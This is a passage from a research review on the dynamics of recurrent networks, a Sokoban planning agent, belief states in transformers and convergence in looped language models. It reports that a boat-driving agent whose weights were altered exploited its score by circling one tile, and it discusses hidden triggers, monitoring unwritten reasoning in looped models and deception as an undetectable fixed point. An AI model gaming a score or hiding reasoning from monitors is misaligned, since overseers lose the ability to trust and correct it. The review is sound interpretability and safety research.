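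Smith and colleagues train a second network alongside the first. The second network outputs a point for each state, and the training penalizes errors in the linear approximation around that point. On the 3-bit task, this approximation had much less error over whole trajectories than the standard method had when predicting one step at a time. But the penalties also change the first network, so the method suits networks that researchers train in order to analyze them, and can't explain one that already exists.

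Changing inputs are another problem. The search holds the input constant, but a network that reads a review gets a new word at every step, so it never runs for long under the conditions the search assumes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could justify setting the input to zero because their word vectors averaged close to zero, but other tasks may have no such natural choice. Internal noise can also be a problem. In some of the networks in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026), it moves the fixed points away from where a noise-free search places them.

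The search is not guaranteed to find every fixed point. It usually starts from states that the network visits in ordinary operation, so if only a rare input leads to an attractor, there may be no starting state near it. This is a serious gap for safety, because testers would want to find a hidden state that only an unusual trigger can produce.

### What thousands of networks have in common

A mechanism found in one network may be an accident of its design or its random starting weights. To test this, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). The tasks were the 3-bit memory, the sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks differed in recurrent architecture, activation function, size, penalty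 on large weights, and random starting weights.

The researchers first compared the geometry of the hidden states by measuring how well a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's. By this measure, networks clustered by design and nonlinear function. They then compared the fixed points. For the 3-bit task, they started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The resulting maps of which fixed points lead to which were very similar across all designs.

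The geometric measure could be badly misleading. In the signal-adding task, it rated trained networks that used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, as more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks, even though all of the trained networks and none of the untrained ones could do the task. A similarity score is therefore weak evidence of whether two models compute their answers in the same way. The arrangement of fixed points was a better guide for these tasks.

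The networks were less alike than the word "universality" suggests. The method could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the rest. These were under 10 percent of the total but included the clearest potential exceptions. In the signal-adding task, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the nonlinear function. The simplest recurrent design stored the total in one mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while LSTMs and similar designs spread it over many modes.

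### How many solutions one task allows

Networks trained on the same task can learn different dynamics, although a recent survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), still describes them as converging to equivalent ones. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) describes four mechanisms for a single memory task. Some networks held the memory at a fixed point, some on a slow path toward one, some in a repeating cycle, and some used a mixture. The networks also failed in different ways. Noise could push a fixed-point memory into the wrong basin, while in a slow-path network it pushed the state off the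 correct path.

Small details of the task can determine which mechanism a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), networks trained to respond after a delay learned either slow points or a cycle, depending on the learning rate and the structure of the task. Adding a period after the response could change which one they learned. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also finds several internal structures for one task and warns against drawing conclusions from a single training run.

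A task may have other solutions even when ordinary training always reaches the same one. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on the 3-bit task from different starting weights, and all of them reached essentially the same solution. They then trained new networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to reconstruct an ordinary network's activity. The first two stored the bits in oscillations. One had no fixed point that stabilized any of the eight outputs, and the other had a fixed point for each output, but all eight were unstable.

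The alternative networks produced slightly less clean outputs than ordinary networks, which usually did better under training conditions. But with strong noise, the second alternative outperformed the ordinary networks on the 3-bit task. Stable fixed points are therefore neither necessary for this memory nor always the best way to implement it.

*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) explains why training favors approximate line attractors in a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find solutions with small weights. For all but very short delays, the solution with the smallest weights is a single mode that barely decays, much like a line attractor.

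If the aim is instead to keep the units' activity low, the best solutions resemble a chain that passes the signal from one direction to the next and amplifies it just before it is needed. Such networks are more sensitive to noise, and the directions in which their activity varies most are not the ones that most influence the output. Researchers often plot fixed points using only the two or three directions with the most variation, so they could miss the directions that matter most to the output.

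These alternatives can be close to the ordinary solution. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) began with trained 3-bit, 64-unit networks that each had eight stable fixed points. They repeatedly looked for a change to the weights that barely affected the outputs, took a small step in that direction and corrected any errors.

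After enough random steps of this kind, all eight fixed points had disappeared. The hidden state kept moving within eight separate regions, mainly in directions that don't affect the readout, so the outputs stayed constant. By the researchers' similarity measures, this network was about as different from the original as an independently trained one, so it was hard to tell from these scores that its fixed points were gone.

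Huang and colleagues also steered the changes to make the networks as different from the original as possible. All the networks were more than 99.9 percent accurate on the task, but one was less robust to disturbances of its hidden state, and another gradually lost its memory when the delay was longer. Testing with longer delays could have revealed the second weakness without examining the network's internals, but analyzing the dynamics gives a reason to run that test. The absence of fixed points is not a reliable warning by itself, though, since the network that had lost all eight still gave stable outputs.

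According to Huang and colleagues, the Kempner Institute's study of 3,400 recurrent networks found that separately trained networks differed less in their dynamics when the task was harder or the networks were larger. But in Huang and colleagues' own experiments with image classifiers, larger networks had more directions in which the weights could change with little effect on the outputs. So even if a large model learns the same mechanism every time it is trained, that doesn't show that the task requires that mechanism.

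In another experiment, Huang and colleagues preserved only a network's score and let its behavior change. They trained ten agents without recurrent connections to drive a boat around a track, then changed the agents' weights while holding constant an imperfect score that counted visits to marked tiles. Three agents stopped making progress and moved on and off a single tile to collect points. This change would be obvious from watching the boat but not from the score.

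## Plans and memories that persist in hidden state

The recurrent networks in the previous section stored bits or running totals because their tasks required it. Networks that carry forward information they weren't explicitly trained to store are more interesting for safety. Researchers have found a clear case in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its hidden state holds a plan for its coming moves.

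Persistent internal state is information that a network carries from one step to the next, rather than re-reading it from the current input, and that affects its later behavior. The input, the weights and external notes can have similar effects, but they are not persistent internal state. If a game shows the whole board at every move, a network can re-read the position of a wall and does not need to remember it. The weights hold what the network learned in training, but they are the same in every game, so they contain no record of the current one. An agent's notes, such as a to-do list in a file, persist outside the network, where people can read, edit or delete them.

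To show that a network has persistent internal state, researchers need to decode the information from its activations (the numbers it computes while running), show that the network carries the information across steps rather than recomputing it each time, and show that changing it changes later behavior. The disconnected counter described earlier meets the first two requirements but not the third, because changing it doesn't affect what the network does later.

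### A plan in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million weights that learned the game by trial and error. The network earned rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and received a penalty of 0.1 for every move. It had no built-in planner or simulator of the game.

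Before each move, the network receives a picture of the 10-by-10 board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square. The network runs through the three layers three times, picks a move, and carries the channels over to the next move. Since the picture shows everything relevant, a player with unlimited computing power would need no memory. The network's memory is useful only for keeping the results of computation it has already done.

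Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to read future moves from the hidden state. For each square, a probe predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual pushes the probe found, was 86 out of 100. The probe predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

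Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used similar probes on their own copy of this design. Probes given only the board did far worse, so it is unlikely that the probes on the network were computing the plan themselves.

They then tested whether the agent used the plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they edited the hidden state to remove the short route and add the first step of the long one. When they edited the layer that responded best, the agent walked the long route in 99 percent of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 81 percent. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 28 and 4 percent. The researchers repeated part of the edit at every move, so the result shows that the hidden state controls the moves, but not that a single edit persists.

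On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box in 49 percent of attempts. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in about 82 percent of cases. Whether a change lasted depended on the alternatives, because the network keeps its plan from step to step but also revises it based on the board. In a level with two equally good routes, an edit on the first step alone settled the agent's choice, much as a single input can switch the one-unit network. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed an imposed detour for the four steps in which the researchers kept editing, then dropped it for a shorter path.

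A more direct test of persistence is to erase what the network carries over. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, set the carried-over values of selected channels to zero, so the network had to recompute them from a single picture. Erasing the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 58 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels explains only part of this gap, since erasing 37 plan channels chosen at random still reduced the share by 41 percent.

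This test matters because a network without memory can also have a readable plan, so finding the same plan at every step does not show that a network remembers it. The 2024 study included a ResNet, which starts from scratch with every picture. A probe on its activations had an F1 score of 84.5 and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80 percent accuracy. The ResNet's plan did not improve during the game, because the network recomputed it at each move. The ResNet solved 59 percent of medium-difficulty levels and the recurrent network 77 percent, although the ResNet had more than twice as many weights.

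### Walking in circles to gain time

The recurrent agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which leaves the board unchanged and reduces its reward with each step. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent gains computing time by circling, since every extra move gives the network three more runs through its layers. Most circles begin in the first five moves of a level, when the plan is least complete.

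They compared moves within circles to other moves made equally far into a game:

| Measure of the decoded plan | In a circle | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start | 51 | 68 |
| Rise in F1 score per move | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added per move | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The agent thus tends to walk in circles when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster than usual while it does so.

Other experiments support this explanation. When the researchers showed the network the opening picture for six extra steps before letting it move, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with a pause of the same length, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained versions of the network that could choose to stand still. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent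 stood still instead of walking, while the total time spent on both hardly changed.

Taufeeque and colleagues call most of this pacing deliberate. Their evidence shows that training favored it and that it serves a purpose, but not that the network represents what it is doing. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a circle had an F1 score of only 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes.

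### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) explain much of the algorithm and read the plan without probes. In what they call a path channel, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box from there in the channel's direction or move that way itself. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover the moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push. Once the earlier push is over, the network copies the later one into a short-term channel.

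The plan grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as small tables of weights called plan extension kernels spread high values from square to square. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a dead end and erase it from the plan. When two routes for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. To test these mechanisms, the researchers removed the connections that carry the suppression, and both routes stayed active. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall.

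This account also explained a failure on large boards. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. On much larger ones, the values in the path channels faded as a route got longer, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. This fading resembles that of the memories in the previous section that decay because an eigenvalue is slightly too small. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, which raised the largest zig-zag level the network could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. The network also solved a maze-like level at 40 by 40, where it had previously failed at 30 by 30. A factor of 1.4 was too large. On a 40-by-40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere changed erratically.

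The researchers also started the network with two unfinished routes planted by hand in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and took the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it took the short one. The visible board was the same both times, so only the planted hidden state can explain the difference. The experiment also shows that the network does not compare lengths. It usually finds short routes because they are complete sooner.

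The paper reports similar structures in four other networks trained from different starting weights. The explanation is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels and cannot say when the agent will switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### What an observer of the moves would have concluded

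Someone who saw only a few games would probably have dismissed the circles as a defect. A more careful observer could have inferred that the network has a memory. When a circle closes, the picture is the same as when it began, but the agent now does something else. A memoryless network that always picks its top-scoring move would walk the same circle forever. (If the network picks moves at random, it could also leave the circle by chance, so the observer would need many games.)

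Researchers can learn more by changing the network's inputs, which requires no access to its internals. Guez and colleagues, who introduced the network's design in 2019, had already found that it solves more levels if it sees the first image several times before moving. Another such experiment replaces the agent's circling with pauses. An observer could also predict the agent's future moves by running a copy of the network in a simulated game, because Sokoban's rules are simple and deterministic.

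Reading the hidden state shows what the agent is about to do before it makes an irreversible move, without a simulator. That would be valuable for agents in the real world, because nobody can simulate the real world exactly. But the Sokoban researchers knew what a plan would look like in this game, and they trained their probes on moves that the agent went on to make. Such a probe may miss a plan for a situation absent from its training data. The later work on path channels depends less on such examples, but it required a close study of one small network.

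### What a transformer carries forward

A standard transformer has no hidden state that it feeds back into its first layer. It does keep activations while it generates a text, and these can look like a memory. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, write what one attention unit adds to the token at position d as

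c(d) = Σ A(d,s) v(s), summed over all positions s up to d

Here the value v(s) is the information from position s, and the attention weight A(d,s) comes from matching a key for position s with a query for position d. No token receives information from later tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore caches them instead of recomputing them for every new token.

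The tokens and the weights completely determine the contents of the cache. In the first layer, each key and value depends only on a token and its position. In the second, it depends on vectors that the first layer computed from the tokens up to that point, and so on through the stack. If the cache is deleted, running the same text through the model again produces the same numbers, apart from rounding errors. But the tokens must include everything the model has read. Some software could drop the oldest tokens but keep the cached vectors of later ones, which may hold traces of the missing text.

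The text may still not show what the model has computed. A model can compute something at an early token, store it in the cached vectors there, and use it many tokens later without ever writing it out. Editing those vectors would then change the later output. But this information can only move up through the layers, so a vector that leaves layer 10 can affect later tokens only in layer 11 and above. The Sokoban network, by contrast, sends the output of its last layer back to its first, so it can keep improving the same plan. A standard transformer can send a result back to its first layer only by writing a token.

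Saving a model's cache between requests only avoids processing the same text again. Text and other external memory carry information from one request to the next. If a chatbot refers to something a user said last week, either the software has put old messages or saved notes back into the prompt, or someone has since trained the model on them.

A plan can therefore outlast a call if a person or program stores it outside the model, or if the model works it out again from its input. The memoryless Sokoban network recomputed its plan at every move. Deleting an agent's notes may therefore not remove a plan that the model would reconstruct from the task description, and reading the notes may not reveal it. This argument does not cover language models with recurrent layers, such as Mamba, because a developer could save and restore their hidden state between calls.

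### What an optimal predictor must represent

The theory of prediction specifies what information a sequence model needs, whether it carries that information forward or recomputes it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, apply this theory to data from a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random among states an observer cannot see and emits a token with each move. An optimal predictor must keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. The paper calls this list of probabilities a belief state, in a purely statistical sense. After token x, the list η becomes

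η' = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The table T(x) gives the probability of moving from any hidden state to any other while emitting x. The denominator is the sum of the new entries, so dividing by it makes them add up to 1.

One of the paper's examples is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point has to infer its position in the cycle.

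| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After 10 and after 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A model that kept only its next-token probabilities could not tell these cases apart and would make worse predictions one step later. Belief states are thus the probabilistic counterpart of the sets of equivalent histories discussed earlier.

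Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and found a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief states, even for a process whose belief states form a fractal. In another process, many of the 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. For this process, distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the model's representations, while differences in next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 percent. The model therefore kept distinctions between belief states that don't affect the probabilities of the next token but do affect those of longer continuations.

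In theory, a recurrent network must hold everything relevant about the past in its hidden state to predict as well as possible, because it cannot look back at earlier inputs. This conclusion follows less directly for a transformer, which can. One hand-built transformer predicts the 36-state process perfectly without a linear representation of its belief states.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found the same arrangement of belief states in recurrent networks and transformers. They also found it for processes that a small model based on the mathematics of quantum theory can generate but no finite hidden Markov model can. The networks ran on ordinary computers. Because the arrangement is the same whether or not a network carries a state forward, decoding a belief state is not evidence of persistent memory.

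Piotrowski and colleagues show how a one-layer transformer approximates belief states without such a memory. The exact rule updates the previous belief with each new token. Attention instead computes a new sum at each token, adding a separate correction for every earlier token, with weights that shrink with distance. In one of their examples, the weight falls by a factor of 0.55 per token, so a token ten places further back counts for about 0.3 percent as much. The sum is an approximation because it treats the tokens as independent evidence. The MLP then brings the result close to the correct belief state.

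A full belief state would be enormous for a world with many parts, because it needs a probability for each combination of their states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five independent processes. Tracking all combinations would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained models used about 10. When the processes were not quite independent, the models still learned separate representations first, even though this made their predictions less accurate.

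The 2024 paper did not test whether its models use the belief states. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in transformers trained on the joint behavior of two simulated agents that react to each other. The models kept the belief about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream. The researchers replaced one of these beliefs with the belief from a different sequence and left the other unchanged. This moved the next-token probabilities about 98 percent of the way to the exact values for the new pair of beliefs. The method did not work for every process they tried.

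This kind of separation could let people monitor or change what a model infers about one agent at a time. But the separation depended on having both agents' actions in the training data. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, the exact calculation no longer split into two parts, and the ideal number of dimensions rose from 8 to about 22. The trained models also needed more dimensions. All of these experiments used small models and artificial data with known belief states. Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for models trained on natural language, so researchers would first need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are.

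## Movement and convergence across a language model's layers

The belief-state experiments recorded what the residual stream contains at a given layer. Following a token's residual stream vector from layer to layer gives a trajectory, with depth treated as time. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Attention and the MLP each change the vector once per layer, so one pass gives a trajectory of 64 points in 4,096 dimensions.

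A vector's trajectory through the layers can have an attractor only in a loose sense, because there are few layers and each has its own weights. Layer 11 may move a vector a long way even if layer 10 leaves it unchanged. Researchers can still test two weaker properties: whether the vectors for different prompts move closer together over some stretch of layers, and whether a displaced vector returns to its original path.

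### Trajectories through ordinary transformers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B. The distance between successive vectors grew with depth, especially in the last third of the model, so by this measure the state was speeding up rather than settling. The angle between successive vectors shrank, which on its own would suggest convergence. Both can happen because the vectors themselves grow. A step of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 gives a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the old and new vectors, where 1 means the same direction. A step of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 100 gives 0.999, although the state has moved five times as far.

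They tested for attraction by finding the plane in which the trajectories varied most, replacing the vector at one layer with another point in that plane, and letting the remaining layers run. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state came back close to its original path. After displacements at layer 0 it often ended far away, and at layer 31 almost no layers remained in which it could recover. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behavior in the lower layers, but these results suggest that it occurs in the middle ones. The evidence is limited because the displacements used a single prompt and erased everything the vector held outside the plane. A return within the plane also doesn't show that the model recovered its prediction.

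Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each number's value against its rate of change across the layers. The curves made about 11 turns on average, and shuffling the order of the layers reduced this to about zero. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the turns as unstable periodic orbits. But almost any value that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while the rate is negative. The shuffling result shows that the order of the layers matters, but it doesn't show that the state is near a repeating cycle.

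*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes a different claim of oscillation, based on more than 25,000 written chains of reasoning from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Anderson measured the steps from one token to the next at the final layer and found that the average cosine similarity between successive steps was about −0.4 in all four subjects and at both sizes. Anderson suggests that attention and the MLP push in opposite directions, but the measurement can't show this because it doesn't follow movement from layer to layer. A value of −0.4 is also close to the average of about −0.5 expected if the vectors at successive tokens were independent random points, since a jump to an unusual point is normally followed by a jump back toward the middle. Anderson's result therefore doesn't conflict with smooth movement through the layers.

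### Prompts on one subject end up close together

The best evidence for something like basins in an ordinary transformer is that prompts on the same subject cluster. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and Star Wars. The prompts shared almost no keywords, but at layer 24 they clustered by world. Programming languages separated most clearly at layer 19, and natural languages at layer 27.

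The average vector of a cluster carries recognizable content. When the researchers passed the Harry Potter average through the model's output layer, the top tokens included "Hogwarts" and the pound sign, which didn't appear in the prompts. They also used such averages to block questions about particular authors. The system refused to answer whenever a new vector was close enough to the stored average. On the hardest version of a test with fictional authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the text it was supposed to withhold fell from 98 to 20 percent, while its general usefulness score fell only from 62.7 to 61.3.

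Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act as a contraction, a map that brings every pair of points closer together. For each concept they fitted a single map of the form

φ(v) = M v + t

and chose the matrix M, the vector t and the number of repetitions so that applying φ repeatedly to the vectors at layer 0 reproduced those at the clustering layer. They required M to shrink distances. Any such map has exactly one fixed point, which attracts every starting point, so the fitted model has an attractor by construction. That it fits well shows that a contraction can imitate the overall effect of the layers, but the layers themselves don't repeat a single rule.

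Clustering isn't enough to show attraction either, since any good classifier places inputs on the same subject close together. The number of clusters also depends on how finely one examines them. English sentences formed two clusters when they came from two datasets with different styles, and Python programs split by whether they were object-oriented.

### Growth of small differences

In measurements of Pythia, a family of open language models, Farid found that training makes each layer stretch small perturbations more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretch become less aligned. This stretching is the opposite of contraction, which would make small perturbations die out if it happened in every direction.

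How much a displacement grows over several layers depends on how much each layer stretches it and on whether the layers stretch in the same direction. Suppose a layer doubles displacements in one direction and halves them at right angles to it. If the next layer does the same, a displacement in the favored direction grows fourfold over the two layers. If the next layer's favored direction is turned by 90 degrees, every displacement returns to its original size. Growth through the whole model can therefore be less than the product of the largest growth in each layer. *Chaos in reason* separates a layer's effect into the contributions of attention, the MLP, normalization (which rescales vectors to a standard size) and the residual connection that carries the old vector forward.

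Clustering and stretching can occur in the same model. The representations of two questions about Hogwarts may move closer together because the layers shrink differences due to wording, while differences in other directions grow. Describing convergence in an ordinary transformer therefore requires specifying which differences shrink and over which layers.

### Looped models

A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token, so it can have literal fixed points. Ouro 1.4B, for example, has a block of 24 layers, and its developers trained it to run through the block four times. Huginn has a block of four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after, and in training it averaged 32 passes through the block per token.

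Ouro receives the text once, as its starting state, while Huginn starts its loop from random noise and receives the processed text again at every pass. Suppose the state is a single number h, updated by the rule h' = 0.5h + e, where e stands for the text. Then h converges to 2e from any starting value. Without e in the rule, h converges to 0 whatever the text was. A loop that reads the text only once therefore can't pull every starting state to the same point without losing the text, although it could have separate attractors for different texts.

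Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether four looped models converge. They gave each model 256 school math problems with their solutions, ran its loop 128 times, and measured how far the residual stream was from its final value after each pass. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model all receive the text at every pass. Their residual streams approached their final values within a few passes, while Ouro's kept drifting.

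The distance to the final value is zero at pass 128 by definition, so the evidence for convergence is how early that distance becomes small. Ouro's steps also became small, but this is weaker evidence, because steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink toward zero and can still move a state arbitrarily far.

Convergence of the whole block doesn't mean that the state stops changing inside it. Blayney and colleagues prove that each layer in the loop then has its own fixed point, in the sense that the state after that layer is the same in every pass. A two-layer example shows how this works:

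- Layer A turns x into x/2 + 1.
- Layer B turns x into x/2.

One pass through both layers turns x into x/4 + 1/2, which has its fixed point at 2/3. From there, layer A moves the state to 4/3 and layer B brings it back to 2/3, so the state after a given layer is the same on every pass. Neither value is a fixed point of a single layer, since the state would settle at 2 under layer A alone and at 0 under layer B alone. In the converged models, the state likewise follows a closed path, with one point per layer.

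Attention settles along with the state. For a layer whose inputs stay below a size B, Blayney and colleagues' result gives

change in attention pattern ≤ (B κ / √d) × change in state

where κ is the size of the product of the layer's query and key weights, and d is the number of dimensions in which it compares queries with keys. When the state after a layer barely changes from one pass to the next, its attention heads must look at nearly the same tokens with nearly the same weights. They still move information, but they repeat the same work in every pass.

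Some layers still spread their attention over many tokens while others concentrate on one, and this sequence repeats with each pass. In the converted Llama, the layer-by-layer profile of this mixing had a correlation of 0.89 with the original Llama's. Huginn's profile had a correlation of −0.24 with Llama's, which the researchers attribute to Huginn's repeated normalization of the residual stream.

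### Why some loops converge

For models without such normalization, Blayney and colleagues explain part of the difference with linearization. They write one pass as

x' = A x + B e + R(x, e)

Here x is the looping state, e is the text, A and B are now matrices, and R contains the nonlinear effects. Without R, x converges only if every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value. When the text enters only once, A copies the old state forward unchanged, so its eigenvalues are all 1. In the converted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of A was 0.48.

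To test this explanation, they trained small versions of Parcae that differed only in A, which they replaced with a single number. With A set to 0.25, the models remained stable far beyond 16 passes, the maximum used in training. With A set to 1.0, the residual stream kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between Ouro and Huginn, because those two models also differ in size, data and many other ways.

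Some token states in Huginn circle indefinitely or drift slowly in one direction instead of settling at a fixed point. On the math problems, this happened for about 0.02 percent of tokens without a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the input) and 0.14 percent with a long prompt that described the model's character. Replacing every token of that prompt with meaningless padding reduced the share to 0.05 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye.

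### A settled state and a settled prediction

A prediction can become final while the state is still moving, or keep changing as the state moves toward a fixed point. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured the movement of the state and changes in the prediction in eight models. They counted a token as settled if the last steps of its state were less than a quarter as long as the first, a much weaker condition than reaching a fixed point. They also recorded the pass after which the top-scoring token no longer changed.

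| Model | When the text enters | Tokens whose state settled | Tokens whose top prediction was final after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | Once | 10–19% | 76–89% |
| Ouro 2.6B | Once | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| LoopUS | Once | 98–100% | 33% |
| Parcae, Rec-OLMo | Every pass | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| Huginn | Every pass | 98–100% | 33% |

The range of 76 to 89 percent covers the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo. LoopUS reached its final prediction for 96 percent of tokens after two passes, while Huginn needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90 percent. In every model, the states moved about as much on harder math problems as on easier ones, so the amount of movement isn't a reliable sign of a problem's difficulty.

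Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the state at the start of the loop. All the models that read the text once produced broken or unrelated output when the noise was four times as large as the state. The models that reread the text were mostly unaffected even when it was fifty times as large. This shows a very wide basin of attraction in the second group, but the comparison is uneven because the noise damaged the only copy of the prompt in Ouro, while Huginn's starting state was already random.

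The damage in the first group matters for safety because noise twice the size of the state made models misread requests and refuse unreliably. The noise rarely made them comply with harmful requests, affecting at most 4 percent of safety answers. Random noise is a mild test, though, since an attacker with access to the state would search for the most damaging direction.

### Training a loop to converge

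When a looped model's state doesn't settle, extra passes can make the model less accurate, as happened with Ouro. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that after eight passes, Ouro's accuracy on school math problems had dropped 20.5% from its peak. Testing the model at several depths is enough to find this decline, but the dynamical analysis led them to a remedy. They varied the number of passes during training and penalized large eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian, which reduced the drop to 8.3% and raised the peak.

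Stability alone did not ensure correct answers when Yang and colleagues trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers. They tried putting the normalization at different points in the block. In one arrangement, the states grew without limit. In another, they stayed bounded but settled at values that gave wrong answers.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, make the fixed point part of the model's definition. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y₀, and a second, usually smaller network T refines it until it finds a y* for which

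y* = T(y*, y₀)

The model stops when the relative change falls below a set tolerance, so the number of steps varies with the input. A version with 770 million weights outperformed a standard transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on twice as much text.

During training, the first network's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until the researchers could remove the refinement step with little loss of quality. Using the number of steps to measure the model's reasoning would have suggested that the reasoning had disappeared, although the model gave nearly the same answers.

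The opposite error is also possible, because a state can keep moving long after the answer is ready. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied FPRM, a puzzle-solving network with 7 million weights that stops when its state stops changing. Near a solution, they found one mode that flips sign at each step and shrinks very slowly. This mode also affects the rest of the state, so the whole state ends up settling at the mode's slow rate.

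Park and Rusch tested this by removing the slow mode once, near the solution, then letting the unmodified network continue. The network settled sooner and gave the same answer. But when they suppressed the oscillation before the answer had stabilized, performance fell. This kind of movement was evidently part of the computation early on, but later it only delayed convergence.

They then designed a network in which each token's vector can rotate without affecting the answer, and made the stopping test ignore this rotation. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, the network stopped after a median of 27 steps, against 122 for FPRM. On mazes with a single solution, it took slightly more steps than FPRM, 42 against 36. Convergence did not guarantee a correct answer. FPRM met its stopping test on every Sudoku puzzle, but 8.9 percent of its answers were wrong.

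### Reading a loop that writes nothing

A model that reasons in text leaves a record that people can check, even if the record is incomplete. A looped model can do some of its reasoning between passes, where the reasoning exists only as vectors, and Blayney and colleagues warn that people could lose both insight into a model's reasoning and control over it. So far, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, have found no sign that looped models' written reasoning is systematically harder to monitor than that of comparable ordinary models, although extra passes made it harder on some tasks.

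Checking the unwritten part requires access to the internal states. Convergence shows that further passes would leave the output about the same, but it reveals little about what those states contain, since a correct answer, a mistake and a deliberate deception could all be fixed points.

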